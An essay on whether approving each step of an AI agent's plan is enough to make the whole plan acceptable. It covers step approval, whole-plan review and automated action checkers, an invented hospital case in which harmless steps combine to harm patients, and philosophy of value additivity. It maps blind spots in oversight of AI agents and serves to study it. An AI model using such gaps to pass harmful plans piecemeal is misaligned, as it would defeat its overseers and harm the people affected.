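# Can the moral acceptability of an AI plan be assessed piece by piece?

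## What it means to judge a plan step by step

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a user's task by taking actions, such as searching files, running commands, sending messages and changing records. Its plan is the ordered series of actions it proposes or carries out to reach the goal, and may run to hundreds of steps. One obvious way to oversee an agent is to have a reviewer, either a person or a second AI model, approve or reject each step. Anyone who relies on those decisions to judge the whole plan is assuming that a plan is morally acceptable if every step in it is.

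### What the reviewer gets to see

Programmers choose between forms of review every day, because coding agents offer several. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the program stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user reads one command, answers, and waits for the next. This is called step approval, in which the reviewer accepts or refuses each step separately.

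The same program has a plan mode, in which the agent can read and explore but not edit anything. The agent ends by showing the user a written plan. The user can approve it and let the work run under automated checks, approve it and still review every edit, or send the agent back to plan further. Whole-plan review means that the reviewer accepts or refuses the plan as a whole before the work starts. A user can follow it with step approval, as in the second option.

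History-aware review is step approval in which the reviewer also sees the steps already taken and their results. Codex, the coding agent of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, has a closely matching feature in which a separate agent handles approvals in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this agent normally receives the user's messages, the relevant earlier actions with their outputs, and the action now up for approval. The reviewing agent rules only on actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration with 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to the reviewer and the other 9,280 ran without review.

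Anthropic's own automated check falls between step approval and history-aware review. The company made it the default on most subscription plans in August 2026, partly because permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The checking model receives the user's messages and most of the agent's earlier actions, but not the results of those actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the engineers leave out the results because a web page or file may contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead the checker. They also withhold the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to make a bad decision. They acknowledge that, as a result, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the checker cannot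 tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

A step is one action that a reviewer judges as a unit, and the system's designer chooses how large that unit is. When Claude Code's agent joins several commands into a chain, the checker treats the whole chain as one action. A reviewer can therefore judge the same two commands separately or together, and if the chain is long enough, approving a step means approving the whole plan. So the claim that every step was acceptable has no definite meaning until someone specifies where one step ends and the next begins.

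### The waiting list

Suppose that a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list. (The case is invented.) The agent proposes to:

1. list the patients whom no doctor has seen for a year;
2. write to ask them whether they still need the appointment;
3. remove those who do not answer in 14 days;
4. close a little-used evening phone line to save money;
5. publish the new figure.

The letters go out on a Monday and invite patients to reply on a web form or by phone. On the same day, the agent takes step 3 and sets the booking system to remove everyone who has not replied by day 14. On Tuesday it closes the evening line. But some patients have no internet at home and cannot make private calls at work, so the evening line was their only way to reply. On day 14 they lose their places, though they are as ill as before, and the hospital then publishes a shorter list.

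Each step has a decent defence on its own. Hospitals need to know who is still waiting, since some patients recover and others find treatment elsewhere. Croydon Health Services' *Waiting List Validation* tells patients that the London hospital trust will ask them every 12 weeks whether they still need their place. Some hospitals also remove patients who don't reply. In the Irish county of Mayo, hospitals took thousands of people off their lists over two and a half years for not answering a periodic letter, according to the Connaught Telegraph's *Row as thousands of Mayo patients removed from hospital waiting lists* (2026). Few people used the phone line, and the published figure is a correct count.

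A competent reviewer might reject step 3 as bad on its own, and at a real hospital that objection would have force. A British government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services* cites guidance that a clinician must agree before a hospital returns any patient to the doctor who referred them, and Croydon sends two reminders. The example assumes, though, that the hospital has met whatever standard applies to such removals and that 14 days is enough time for anyone who has a way to reply. Under those assumptions, the problem comes from how step 4 affects step 3.

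The harm is also due to timing. If the agent closed the line on day 15 instead, the five steps would be worded the same and the hospital would save almost as much money, but everyone who wanted to keep a place would have had a way to say so. A reviewer who goes only by the description of each step would give the same five answers for both versions, and so could not tell the harmful version from the harmless one. People who run such exercises seem to know that timing matters. According to NHS England's *General practice patient list validation* (2026), when family doctors' practices in England clean up their registers, staff complete every check and every attempt at contact before they start the removal process, and patients have several ways to respond.

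Step 4 looks different under each of the three forms of review. Under step approval, the reviewer sees a request to close a phone line that hardly anyone calls. Under whole-plan review, the reviewer sees steps 3 and 4 together, which helps, but the plan may not give the dates, and nobody knows yet who will be on the list from step 1. A history-aware reviewer knows by step 4 that the letters have gone out and the deadline is running, and has the list, which may include patients with no email address on file. That reviewer could still miss the connection between these facts and closing the phone line. A checker that receives the agent's actions without their results would have a record of the letters but not of those patients.

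### Good, permissible, and possible to tell

"Acceptable" has so far covered three different things, and arguments about step approval often slide from one to another.

A plan can be good or bad, and its value comes in degrees. If one plan gets 300 people treated sooner and another gets 200, the first is better in that respect. The essay *value theory* (2014), on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's website, distinguishes the theory of value, which is about which states of affairs are good or evil, from the theory of the right, which is about which actions are right or wrong. Philosophers also distinguish what is valuable as a means from what has final value, the value a thing has for its own sake (many authors call it intrinsic value). A shorter waiting list is valuable as a means to the patients' health and relief, which have final value if anything in the example does. A list that is shorter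 only because ill people have dropped off it does not have that value as a means.

A plan can also be permissible, meaning it is not morally wrong to carry out. Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, notes that "permissible", "forbidden" and "obligatory" can be defined in terms of one another. An action is forbidden if it is not permissible, and obligatory if it is forbidden not to do it. Unlike "good", these terms do not come in degrees; someone deciding what to do is not looking to conclude that an action is a bit obligatory. Tappolet argues that one prohibition can take priority over another without either being a matter of degree. A person who must either lie or kill ought to lie, but this does not mean that killing is more forbidden than lying.

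The difference between a step's value and its permissibility matters when judging a whole plan from its steps. If each of ten steps has some amount of value, one can at least ask for the total. Permissions can't be added up in this way, so inferring that a plan is permissible because each step is requires a separate principle, usually called agglomeration, which needs its own defence.

An act that produces the most value may still be impermissible, as a well-known case called Transplant suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes a doctor who could save five dying patients by secretly killing a sixth, who came in for routine tests, and sharing out the organs. Five lives are worth more than one, yet most people think the operation is plainly wrong. Some utilitarians accept it, at least in the artificial circumstances of the story, because they hold that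 an act is right exactly when no alternative would bring about more good. Even on that view, how much good an act does and whether it is permissible are separate questions, although utilitarians use the answer to the first to settle the second.

Whether a plan is acceptable is a separate question from whether a reviewer can tell. According to the encyclopedia, most consequentialists offer their principle as a criterion of what makes an act right, not as a procedure for making decisions. Similarly, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but a golfer does not calculate forces before a shot. Closing the phone line on Tuesday harms patients whether or not anyone in the building could have worked that out.

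Philosophers disagree about how far a reviewer's ignorance affects whether the act is right. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident. Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly, if actual consequences determine rightness, but she did nothing wrong if only foreseeable consequences count. A clerk who approves the closure without knowing about the letters is harder to excuse than Alice, because checking the agent's log would have revealed them.

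If reviewers in an experiment approve a harmful plan step by step, the approval rate alone doesn't show why. They may have overlooked a wrong step, or they may have judged every step correctly even though the plan as a whole was unacceptable. More careful reviewers doing the same job could fix only the first problem.

### How acceptable steps combine badly

In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) observe that actions harmless on their own may become harmful when an agent combines them, and they want safeguards to check both the single action and the combination. But "combination" covers at least three different things, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

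Steps can interact, so that one changes what another does. On the waiting list, the deadline does no harm while patients can reply, and closing the line does little harm when no deadline is running, but the two together harm patients. To catch an interaction, a reviewer has to understand what the steps cause and usually has to know when they happen.

Small risks or harms can also accumulate, even when no step affects any other. If each step an agent takes has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing some patient's record, the chance of at least one exposure in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5 percent for five steps and 63 percent for a hundred. A reviewer who tolerates a 1 percent risk per step will approve all hundred, applying the standard correctly every time. A running total of the risk would help this reviewer much more than insight into causes.

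Steps that are each acceptable alone can also break a commitment together. Suppose the hospital has promised patients that they can always reach someone outside office hours, and it keeps this promise with the evening line and a Saturday desk. It may close either one, but closing both breaks the promise, even if nobody tries to get in touch that month. This is hard for the reviewer to catch, because they need to know that the promise exists and what else the agent has already closed.

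A pair of steps can go wrong in more than one of these ways at once. If the letter in step 2 had explicitly told patients they could ring in the evening for the next fortnight, closing the line on Tuesday would have broken a written promise as well as cutting off their replies.

### The answers on offer

People who have thought about wholes and parts, in ethics and in the oversight of AI, disagree about what follows for plans. The main answers are these:

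- Approving every step is enough, because a plan is acceptable if all its steps are.
- A whole can have final value that the values of its parts do not explain.
- Two actions can each be permissible while doing both is not.
- A long series of trivial steps can end badly although no step in it was wrong.
- The whole plan must be judged first, and the verdict on each step depends on the verdict on the plan.
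- Each step can be judged singly after all, provided that the judgment takes in its full circumstances, the other steps among them.

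## The view that approving every step is enough

The simplest answer is that a plan is acceptable if all its steps are, so a reviewer who has approved every step has nothing left to check. The waiting list example makes this look naive. But some familiar things can be checked part by part, and a defender of step approval can cite proofs, rules that forbid particular acts, and bills.

### Wholes that their parts settle

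A proof is valid if every inference in it is valid. A checker who has no idea where the argument is heading can take one line at a time, confirm that it follows from the earlier lines it relies on, and go on to the next. After the last line there is nothing more to ask about the proof as a whole. This works because a valid inference never leads from truths to a falsehood, so if the premises are true, every later line is true as well. (Developers who reward a language model for each correct step of its reasoning are counting on something similar.)

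A plan can have the same structure. Suppose the reviewer asks of each step whether it leaves every patient able to reply before the deadline. If patients can reply at the start and no step changes that, they can reply at the end. Closing the evening phone line on Tuesday fails this test. But someone has to choose the right property in advance, and the reviewer has to know what the earlier steps did, just as someone checking a proof needs the earlier lines. Also, no later line of a proof can make an earlier inference invalid, but closing the phone line on Tuesday makes Monday's deadline harmful after the reviewer has approved it.

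Rules of the form "never do X" give a more practical comparison. If a hospital forbids its agent to delete patients' records, and no step deletes one, the plan follows the rule. A reviewer can check this without understanding the plan, and many of the acts people most want to keep agents from, such as sending records to strangers, seem to be checkable in the same way. This assumes that a single step either does the forbidden thing or doesn't, which is true of deleting a record but not of everything a rule might forbid. An agent could break a rule against spending more than £10,000 without a signature by making two payments of £6,000. Similarly, it takes two closures to break the hospital's promise of contact outside office hours. A reviewer can catch such cases by treating several actions as one step, but has to know which actions belong together.

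The total on a bill is the sum of its entries, so if no entry is negative, the total isn't negative either. By the same reasoning, if no step does more harm than good, neither does the plan. This comparison covers more than the others, because it includes harms that nobody thought to write a rule against. It also requires more assumptions. Each step must have a value of its own, a reviewer must be able to enter that value without looking at the other entries, nothing can be counted twice, and the total must settle whether the plan is acceptable. People who object to the Transplant operation will deny the last assumption. Even if all this is granted, judging a plan by its total is more lenient than approving every step, because good steps can outweigh a bad one in the total, while a reviewer who has to approve every step will stop at the bad one.

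### Additivity and separability

The comparison with a bill depends on additivity, the claim that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its non-overlapping parts. If V is the value of a plan and v is the value of a step taken alone, then for a plan of *n* steps:

V(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(sₙ)

Separability is the claim that a part makes the same contribution whatever it is combined with. For any step s, and any two sets of other steps A and B:

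V(A with s) − V(A) = V(B with s) − V(B)

If doing nothing has a value of zero, each claim implies the other. If a plan starts from nothing and each step adds its own fixed value, whatever steps are already there, the value of the finished plan is the sum of those values.

Some invented values show how this fails on the waiting list. Step 3, removing the patients who do not reply, is worth +4 because it makes the list more accurate. Step 4, closing the evening line, is worth +2 because it saves money. The other steps count as zero, to keep the arithmetic short. If the line closes while the deadline is running, the interaction between the two steps is worth −20.

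| What the hospital does | Sum of the steps | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 without step 4 | +4 | +4 |
| Step 4 without step 3 | +2 | +2 |
| Both, closing the line on day 15 | +6 | +6 |
| Both, closing the line on Tuesday | +6 | −14 |

Closing the line adds 2 when no deadline is running and subtracts 18 when one is, which separability rules out.

We can write the value of any plan as the sum of the values of its single steps, plus a term for each pair of steps, a term for each triple, and so on up to a term for all the steps together. In the waiting-list case, the term for steps 3 and 4 as a pair is −20. Additivity means that every term beyond those for single steps is zero.

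If approving every step were enough, reviewers would save a great deal of work. A plan of 40 steps has 780 pairs of steps (40 × 39 ÷ 2) and 9,880 triples (40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6). At a minute each, the steps take 40 minutes to check, the pairs take 13 hours and the triples take about 165 hours. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations in all, far too many for anyone to check. Reviewing the whole plan is therefore no guarantee either, because someone who reads it from top to bottom will think about very few of the 780 pairs.

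The count exaggerates the difficulty, since most pairs of steps in a real plan have little to do with each other. If only six of the 40 steps affect how patients can reply, a reviewer worried about replies has to check 15 pairs. But the reviewer can't pick out those six without knowing that patients can use the phone line to reply, and a request to close a little-used line might not include that fact.

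### Arguing from a single difference

Moral philosophers often reason as if separability held. *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels 1975), a short article for doctors on whether killing is in itself worse than letting die, contains the best-known example. Smith stands to inherit money if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath. Jones has the same motive and the same plan, but as he goes in, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the head back under, and the child drowns without his help. Rachels finds Jones's behaviour no better than Smith's. The cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, so Rachels concludes that this difference does not matter in itself. On this view, a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for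 humane reasons.

Arguments of this form are called contrast arguments. They vary one factor, hold everything else fixed, check whether the moral verdict changes, and then apply the result to other cases. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to that last step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objects that Rachels assumes a factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This would follow if the moral status of an act were a sum to which each factor always contributed the same amount. If it is not, killing could be worse than letting die in a hospital even though it is no worse in Smith's bathroom.

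Something is wrong with the inference from one pair of cases to killing in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a different pair can suggest that killing is worse than letting die, so if both pairs were good evidence about killing in general, it would be both worse and not worse. It is also unclear why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply. If they multiply, doubling one factor changes nothing when another is zero. The philosopher Frances Kamm accounts for this sort of variation with a principle of "contextual interaction", according to which a property may work differently in different settings.

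Reviewers of agents also use contrast arguments, usually without noticing. For example, a reviewer might reason that closing a quiet phone line must be fine because another hospital closed one last month and nobody was worse off. This guess is reasonable and usually right, but it supports approval only if the closure has the same effect in both hospitals, and a running deadline changes that effect. A reviewer who has approved the same command fifty times and approves it again without looking relies on the same inference.

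### Brown's test

It would be natural to conclude that additivity is a substantial and rather dubious doctrine. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that for many kinds of thing it is hardly a doctrine at all. Brown is concerned with final value, and mostly with the value of propositions, such as that a certain person is happy. The obvious way to write additivity for propositions is:

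v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

This rule has the absurd consequence that everything has a value of zero. If Y is the same as X, then "X and Y" is just X, so v(X) = v(X) + v(X). This is true only if v(X) is zero, and X could be anything. Philosophers have used additivity against a view they find in Kant, that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. The naive rule conflicts with that view, but also with every other view on which one thing is better than another.

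The rule goes wrong because it counts some things twice. In Brown's scheme, a proposition contains as parts whatever it entails. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both entail "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts this shared part once for each. Brown's corrected rule adds to X only the largest part of "X and Y" that does not overlap with X:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

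Replacing Y with X now shows only that "not-X or X" has no value. Nobody should object to that, since "not-X or X" is true whatever happens.

Having corrected the rule, Brown proves that it places no constraint on the values of complete possibilities, those that settle everything that matters. Whatever values someone gives them, there are values for the smallest parts that add up correctly. The waiting list shows how odd these parts are. If all that matters is whether the hospital takes steps 3 and 4, there are four complete possibilities: neither step (0), step 3 alone (+4), step 4 alone (+2), and both during the deadline (−14). Each smallest part rules out exactly one of them, and Brown's formula gives these values:

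| Smallest part | Value |
|---|---|
| The hospital takes at least one of the steps | −2⅔ |
| It does not take step 3 alone | −6⅔ |
| It does not take step 4 alone | −4⅔ |
| It does not take both | +11⅓ |

If the hospital takes both steps, the first three rows are true and add up to −14. If it takes step 3 alone, every row but the second is true, and the sum is +4. The values add up correctly in both cases, but the harm is still there. No agent will ever ask a reviewer to approve "the hospital does not take step 3 alone", and nobody could have worked out these values without first knowing that the two steps together were worth −14.

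Brown anticipates the objection that this is cheating, because the values of the parts are supposed to explain the value of the whole. Brown replies that the question is only whether the sums can match. Brown thinks the explanatory claim is significant but very implausible, since the smallest parts carry the least information. But step approval needs more than matching sums, because the reviewer judges the steps to evaluate the plan and so must know the steps' values first.

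Brown then asks when additivity would matter, and answers that it matters only where parts are "complete", meaning that they can exist on their own. The proposition that either you win the lottery or you are killed is incomplete. It can only be true because one of those things happens, and whether you want it to be true depends on which. A bicycle pedal is complete, because it can exist without a bicycle. So is a quarter of a painting, which the painter could cut out and hang, or the introduction to a song, after which a band could stop. People have practical reasons to care about the value of such parts as well as the value of the whole, and the claim that the values add up can then be false. For paintings Brown thinks it often is. The merit of a picture may lie in the contrast between its two halves, and neither half has that contrast in it. (G. E. Moore called wholes of this kind organic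 unities.)

In *On Brown on the composition of value*, Schwarz disputes the claim that only complete possibilities matter in the case of propositions, pointing out that people deliberate by weighing pros and cons, which are features of possibilities and not whole possibilities. Schwarz also finds Brown's additive values peculiar. If all complete possibilities were equally good, it would seem that every less specific proposition should be equally good too, yet on Brown's rule a proposition with more parts could have more value. These objections bear on whether Brown's corrected rule captures what people mean by additivity, but they don't affect the point about paintings and pedals.

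### Plans that stop halfway

Brown does not discuss plans. Brown's argument is about final value, whereas most steps in a plan have value only as means. Applying the test to plans therefore goes beyond what Brown defends, but the result seems fairly clear.

Someone can halt a plan after any step. The hospital could take the first three steps of the waiting-list plan and leave the evening line open, or take the first four and never publish a figure. The agent might have proposed each of these initial segments without the later steps, so each is complete in Brown's sense. Some single steps are not complete, because they depend on earlier ones. The hospital cannot remove patients for failing to answer a letter that nobody sent. Closing the evening line is complete, since the hospital could do it at any time, with or without the rest of the plan.

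That gives three courses of action that the hospital could actually take: the first three steps, worth +4; closing the line by itself, worth +2; and the first four steps, worth −14 if the line closes on Tuesday. Each value can be assessed without deriving it from the others, so whether the first two add up to the third is a substantive question about the hospital, and they don't. A defender of step approval therefore can't rely on Brown's result that additivity is compatible with any values for wholes. That result requires the freedom to choose peculiar parts, whereas a reviewer has to assess the steps the plan contains.

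Judging steps separately can also lead a reviewer to reject a good plan. Suppose a hospital replaces its booking system by switching off the old one and then starting the new one. The first step looks bad by itself, so the reviewer may refuse it even if the whole plan is excellent. Worse, the reviewer may approve the first step and then refuse the second because of a small defect, which would leave the hospital unable to book appointments.

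The values of the steps will add up to the value of the plan if each step is valued by the difference it makes to the steps already taken. Step 3 then counts as +4 and step 4 as −18, for a total of −14. This works for every plan, because all the changes together must equal the overall change. If the line closes first and the agent sets the deadline afterwards, the closure counts as +2 and the deadline as −16, so this method assigns the harm to whichever step comes later. Reviewers who had these values would stop the waiting-list plan in time. But to work them out, a reviewer needs to know which letters have gone out and what the next step will do to the people who received them, which means the reviewer is no longer judging the step by itself.

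### Weighing that allows for context

Some philosophers accept that context changes what a factor contributes but still think that factors combine by addition. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, argues that when the sum seems wrong, someone has left out a component. Schwarz enjoys cycling and enjoys music but dislikes doing both at once, because Schwarz also cares about being able to concentrate and the combination prevents it. Similarly, the view attributed to Kant makes sense if people's getting what they deserve has value of its own, alongside virtue and happiness.

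The missing component in the waiting list case is that patients who want to keep their places lose them without a chance to object. If that counts as −20, the accurate list as +4 and the savings as +2, the total is −14, so adding up the things that matter gives the right answer. But the −20 does not belong to step 3 or to step 4, and it would not appear on a form with one box for each step. One can therefore agree with Schwarz about value and still reject step approval.

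I

t is also hard to see what could count against Schwarz's view, as Schwarz more or less acknowledges by treating additivity as a constraint on how to think systematically about value. If no other list of components works, one can treat the complete possibility as the only component, so that the sum has a single entry. The more substantial requirement is a form of separability, on which swapping one component for another always changes the value of the whole in the same direction. Deriving additive numerical values from separability takes further technical assumptions. A reader of the post pointed out that one of these may fail if the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, because the possible values then fall into two groups with a gap between them. Schwarz agreed that this needed more thought.

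In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) defends the idea of weighing reasons for and against an act. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had objected that a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is in the pan, whereas a reason can become stronger or weaker, or even count in the opposite direction, depending on the context. Tucker accepts this about reasons but replies that physical weight depends on context too, since things weigh less in space. A scale requires the weights to be settled before anyone adds them up. Tucker therefore distinguishes a reason's default weight, which it has apart from any particular situation, from its embedded weight, which it has in the case at hand. A promise is normally a reason to do what was promised, but that reason may have no embedded weight if the promise was forced.

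Tucker puts only embedded weights on the scale, and each only once. A phone's weight already includes the weight of the processor inside it, so adding the two would count the processor twice. Likewise, "it would cause pain" and "it would cause severe pain" should not be added together as separate reasons. Tucker also leaves out reasons that merely derive from others. For example, heat and rain may each count against going for a run but count for less together, because what matters is how miserable the run would be, and rain makes the heat easier to bear.

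A harder example has no such overlap. Suppose the reason to benefit Bert weighs 10 when an act can help only him, and likewise for Ernie, but the two reasons together weigh only 18 when the act can help both. Tucker says that each reason weakens the other, so that each has an embedded weight of 9, and 9 + 9 = 18. The philosopher Dalia Drai had worried that moves like this could rescue the scale from any counterexample. Tucker answers that one can't adjust the weights case by case. A factor that strengthens or weakens a reason in one situation should do so across a wide range of situations, and arbitrary adjustments will produce implausible results elsewhere. In this respect, inferring weights from verdicts about acts is like inferring the behaviour of electrons from what scientists can observe.

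This seems a fair answer within the theory of reasons, but it is little help to someone approving steps. If one treats the values on the waiting list as weights, the two steps might have embedded weights of −6 and −8, which splits the harm from the interaction evenly, or +4 and −18, which puts all of it on the closure. Both pairs add up to −14. Symmetry makes an even split natural for Bert and Ernie, but nothing comparable settles how to divide the harm here. However one divides it, the reviewer must know about the interaction before assigning the weights.

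Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that an additive model with separable reasons can't represent some ordinary decisions. Sometimes either of two considerations is enough. For example, you might have promised your grandmother that you would give to homeless people if you could afford it. Giving would also be kind, and you ought to give if either consideration applies. Other decisions require both. A witness in a political trial ought to confirm an accusation only if doing so would be both honest and just, and it might be honest but unjust if the accusation is true but the state bringing the charge is illegitimate.

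Keeling's model gives each factor a weight, which counts in favour of the act if the factor is present and equally against it if the factor is absent. The total is w₁ − w₂ when only the first factor is present and w₂ − w₁ when only the second is. If either factor is enough, both totals have to pass, and if both factors are needed, both totals have to fail. Because one total is the negative of the other, they can both pass or both fail only if they are zero. Zero would then have to count as a pass in the first case and a fail in the second, so no single threshold works for both.

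Keeling considers several repairs. Letting the threshold vary would require something other than the weights to decide which threshold applies, and it would be circular to appeal to the verdicts that the model is supposed to deliver. Making the weights imprecise leaves the same problem, because a permissive rule fits one sort of case and a restrictive rule fits the other. Letting absent factors count for nothing handles cases where either factor is enough, but not cases that require both. Adding a constant to the sum would work for each sort of case separately, but the constant would have to be positive for one and negative for the other. Keeling also objects that nothing in people's deliberation obviously corresponds to such a constant.

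The objection to a constant is less convincing for some of Keeling's everyday examples. You ought to buy a certain plant only if it both needs little water and flowers in summer, but you ought to go into a shop if it sells either of the two things left on your list. If each attraction weighs 10, the plant's price weighs 15 and the minute spent looking in the shop weighs 5, ordinary addition gives the right verdict in both cases. But Keeling intends the background considerations to be balanced, so the dispute is over whether both kinds of case remain once the drawbacks are equal. The trial and the promise are better candidates for such cases, though a defender of addition could look for hidden drawbacks there too.

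Tucker's scale can avoid the dilemma, because the argument requires each factor's weight to stay the same when other factors are added or removed. If honesty counts in favour of the testimony only when the testimony is also just, the witness's case is no longer a problem. But separability then fails, and a reviewer who judges one step without looking at the others relies on it.

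## The view that a whole has value its parts do not explain

Schwarz and Tucker both try to derive the value of a whole from its parts, Schwarz by looking for a missing component and Tucker by letting context settle the weights. G. E. Moore thought the values of the parts sometimes do not add up to the value of the whole, however carefully one lists them. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he warns against assuming that they do, and calls a whole whose value differs from that sum "organic". Moore's subject is final value, which he calls "intrinsic value".

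### Moore's principle

Moore's example is the awareness of something beautiful. Being conscious of a beautiful object seems to be very good in itself, whereas the same object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Moore argues that consciousness alone can't explain the difference, because people are conscious whenever they are aware of anything, and many of those experiences are worth very little even when nothing is wrong with their objects. The value of the whole experience is therefore not the sum of the value of being conscious and the value of the object.

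This argument works only if consciousness has the same value every time it occurs, which Moore accepts. He holds that a part "retains exactly the same value" inside a whole as outside it, so a part that is worthless by itself stays worthless however good the whole is. Inferring that each part must be good because the whole is good would be like inferring that each of two stones is two. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, suggests that Moore thought a part's value stays the same because he believed a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, and so cannot be altered by its surroundings.

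Moore also separates the parts of a good thing from the means to it. If the laws of nature were different, the same good might come about without the means, but it could not exist without its parts. For this reason the −20 on the waiting list is not an organic unity in Moore's sense. Closing the evening phone line while the deadline is running is bad because of what it leads to, and if the hospital let patients reply by text message, the same two steps would do no harm. (Moore mentions that people also call the organs of a body an organic unity because they keep one another going, and declines to use the word that way.)

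Some combinations of steps do seem to raise Moore's problem. Suppose the agent adds a sixth step to the waiting-list plan, a message thanking the clinic's staff for the shorter list. The staff are pleased that so many people no longer need care, and the message has no other effect. Many people would think less of that pleasure if they learned that the list is shorter because ill patients had no way to reply. A reviewer who could predict every effect of every step would stop the plan at the phone-line step, but could still miss what is wrong with the message.

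Later in the book Moore distinguishes the value that something has "as a whole" from the value it has "on the whole". Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, explains the distinction with a case of malicious pleasure. John is pleased at Mary's pain. Suppose that John's being pleased is worth +5, that no other part has any value, and that the entire state is worth −10. The parts come to +5, so there must be a further −15 that belongs to the combination. That −15 is the value of the state as a whole, and −10 is its value on the whole:

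value on the whole = value as a whole + sum of the values of the parts

−10 = −15 + 5

Zimmerman admits that the numbers are made up, but they show that "value as a whole" is an extra entry in the calculation, not the total.

John's pleasure is just as malicious if Mary is not in pain and he only thinks she is, so the −15 is not simply her pain. Moore had made a similar point about cruelty in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, where he finds cruelty equally odious whether the suffering is real or imaginary. He adds that if the amount of suffering stays the same, the state of things gets worse as the cruel person's delight increases. If delight were simply a good that offset the suffering, more of it would make things better.

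The distinction also lets Moore hold that punishment can improve a situation by adding something bad to it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a person's wicked state of mind is worth −10 and goes unpunished. Punishment adds pain worth −3, but the combination of wickedness and pain has a value as a whole of +5. The total is now −8, which is an improvement although both parts are bad. If the pain is worth −8 instead, the total is −13, and the punishment has made things worse on the whole, even though the combination still has its value of +5 as a whole. Whether or not Moore is right about punishment, a theory that only added up the values of the parts could not state this view.

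### Outweighing and defeat

Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher who developed Moore's idea, distinguished organic unities from mixtures of good and bad that are "mere sums." A day with a headache and a happy reunion might be good because the reunion outweighs the headache, but the headache is still bad, and the day would have been better without it. John's pleasure is "defeated," in Chisholm's term, rather than outweighed. The whole in which the pleasure occurs prevents its goodness from counting as it normally would.

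Defeat comes in degrees. Zimmerman calls it mitigation if malicious pleasure is good but less good than pleasure usually is, nullification if it is not good at all, and inversion if it is bad. Moore's remark about cruelty gives a rough way to tell inversion from outweighing, which is to ask whether more pleasure would make the whole better or worse. A happier reunion would have made the day better, whereas things are worse if John enjoys Mary's pain more.

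Noah Lemos, who defends organic unities, offers a parallel from the theory of knowledge. A ball looks red to you, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. Then you learn that you have an eye disorder that makes red things look green and green things look red. This undercuts your original reason entirely, and it would be odd to say that the reason remains but is outweighed. Zimmerman gives a moral case of the same kind. Jane has promised to do something to help John, who is mildly ill, and it turns out to involve killing an innocent person. Few people would say that the promise still counts in favour of the killing but is outweighed.

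Zimmerman agrees that undercutting and outweighing are different, but doubts that the difference helps Moore. When something undercuts a reason, it is natural to say that you would otherwise have had the reason, not that you have it. By analogy, John's pleasure would have been good if it had been about something else. Chisholm and Lemos hold instead that John's being pleased *is* good, even though it is part of something bad. Zimmerman finds that claim odd and thinks the eye disorder example does not support it. He seems right, at least about the example, because the disorder leaves no reason in place, whereas Chisholm needs John's being pleased to remain good even when its goodness is defeated.

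### Parts that change their value

If the ball's looking red can stop being a reason, perhaps John's pleasure can stop being good. This rival account needs no extra entry, because the part itself has a different value in different settings. Kant held something like this about happiness, which he thought was good only when the person who has it has a good will. Philosophers call this kind of value conditional. Christine Korsgaard has defended a conditional reading of organic unities, and Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context.

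Jonathan Dancy holds the same view about reasons, where it is called holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines holism as the doctrine that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may be a reason on the other side. For example, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life.

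Dancy has terms for the ways context does this. A *favourer* is a fact that is a reason for an act. An *enabler* is a fact that makes another fact a reason, and a *disabler* is a fact that stops another fact from being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. The remark's humour is a favourer, since it is a reason to make the remark. The fact that the audience will appreciate it is an enabler, because the humour would not be a reason without it, but it is not a further reason to speak. If the remark is also offensive, that may disable the humour as a reason. Other facts only change how much a reason counts. For example, humour counts for more when the mood in the room is too sombre and a joke would help.

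A critic can resist such examples by saying that Dancy has named only part of the reason. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, discusses a case in which someone borrows a book that the lender turns out to have stolen from a library. Dancy says that the borrower's usual reason to return the book to the lender has vanished. The critic can answer that the full reason was always "I borrowed this from you and it is yours", which counts the same way wherever it is true. Dancy replies that once we start adding circumstances to the reason, we may be unable to stop until it includes nearly every fact about the case. The handout casts doubt on this, because it is hard to think of more than three or four such circumstances in any of Dancy's examples.

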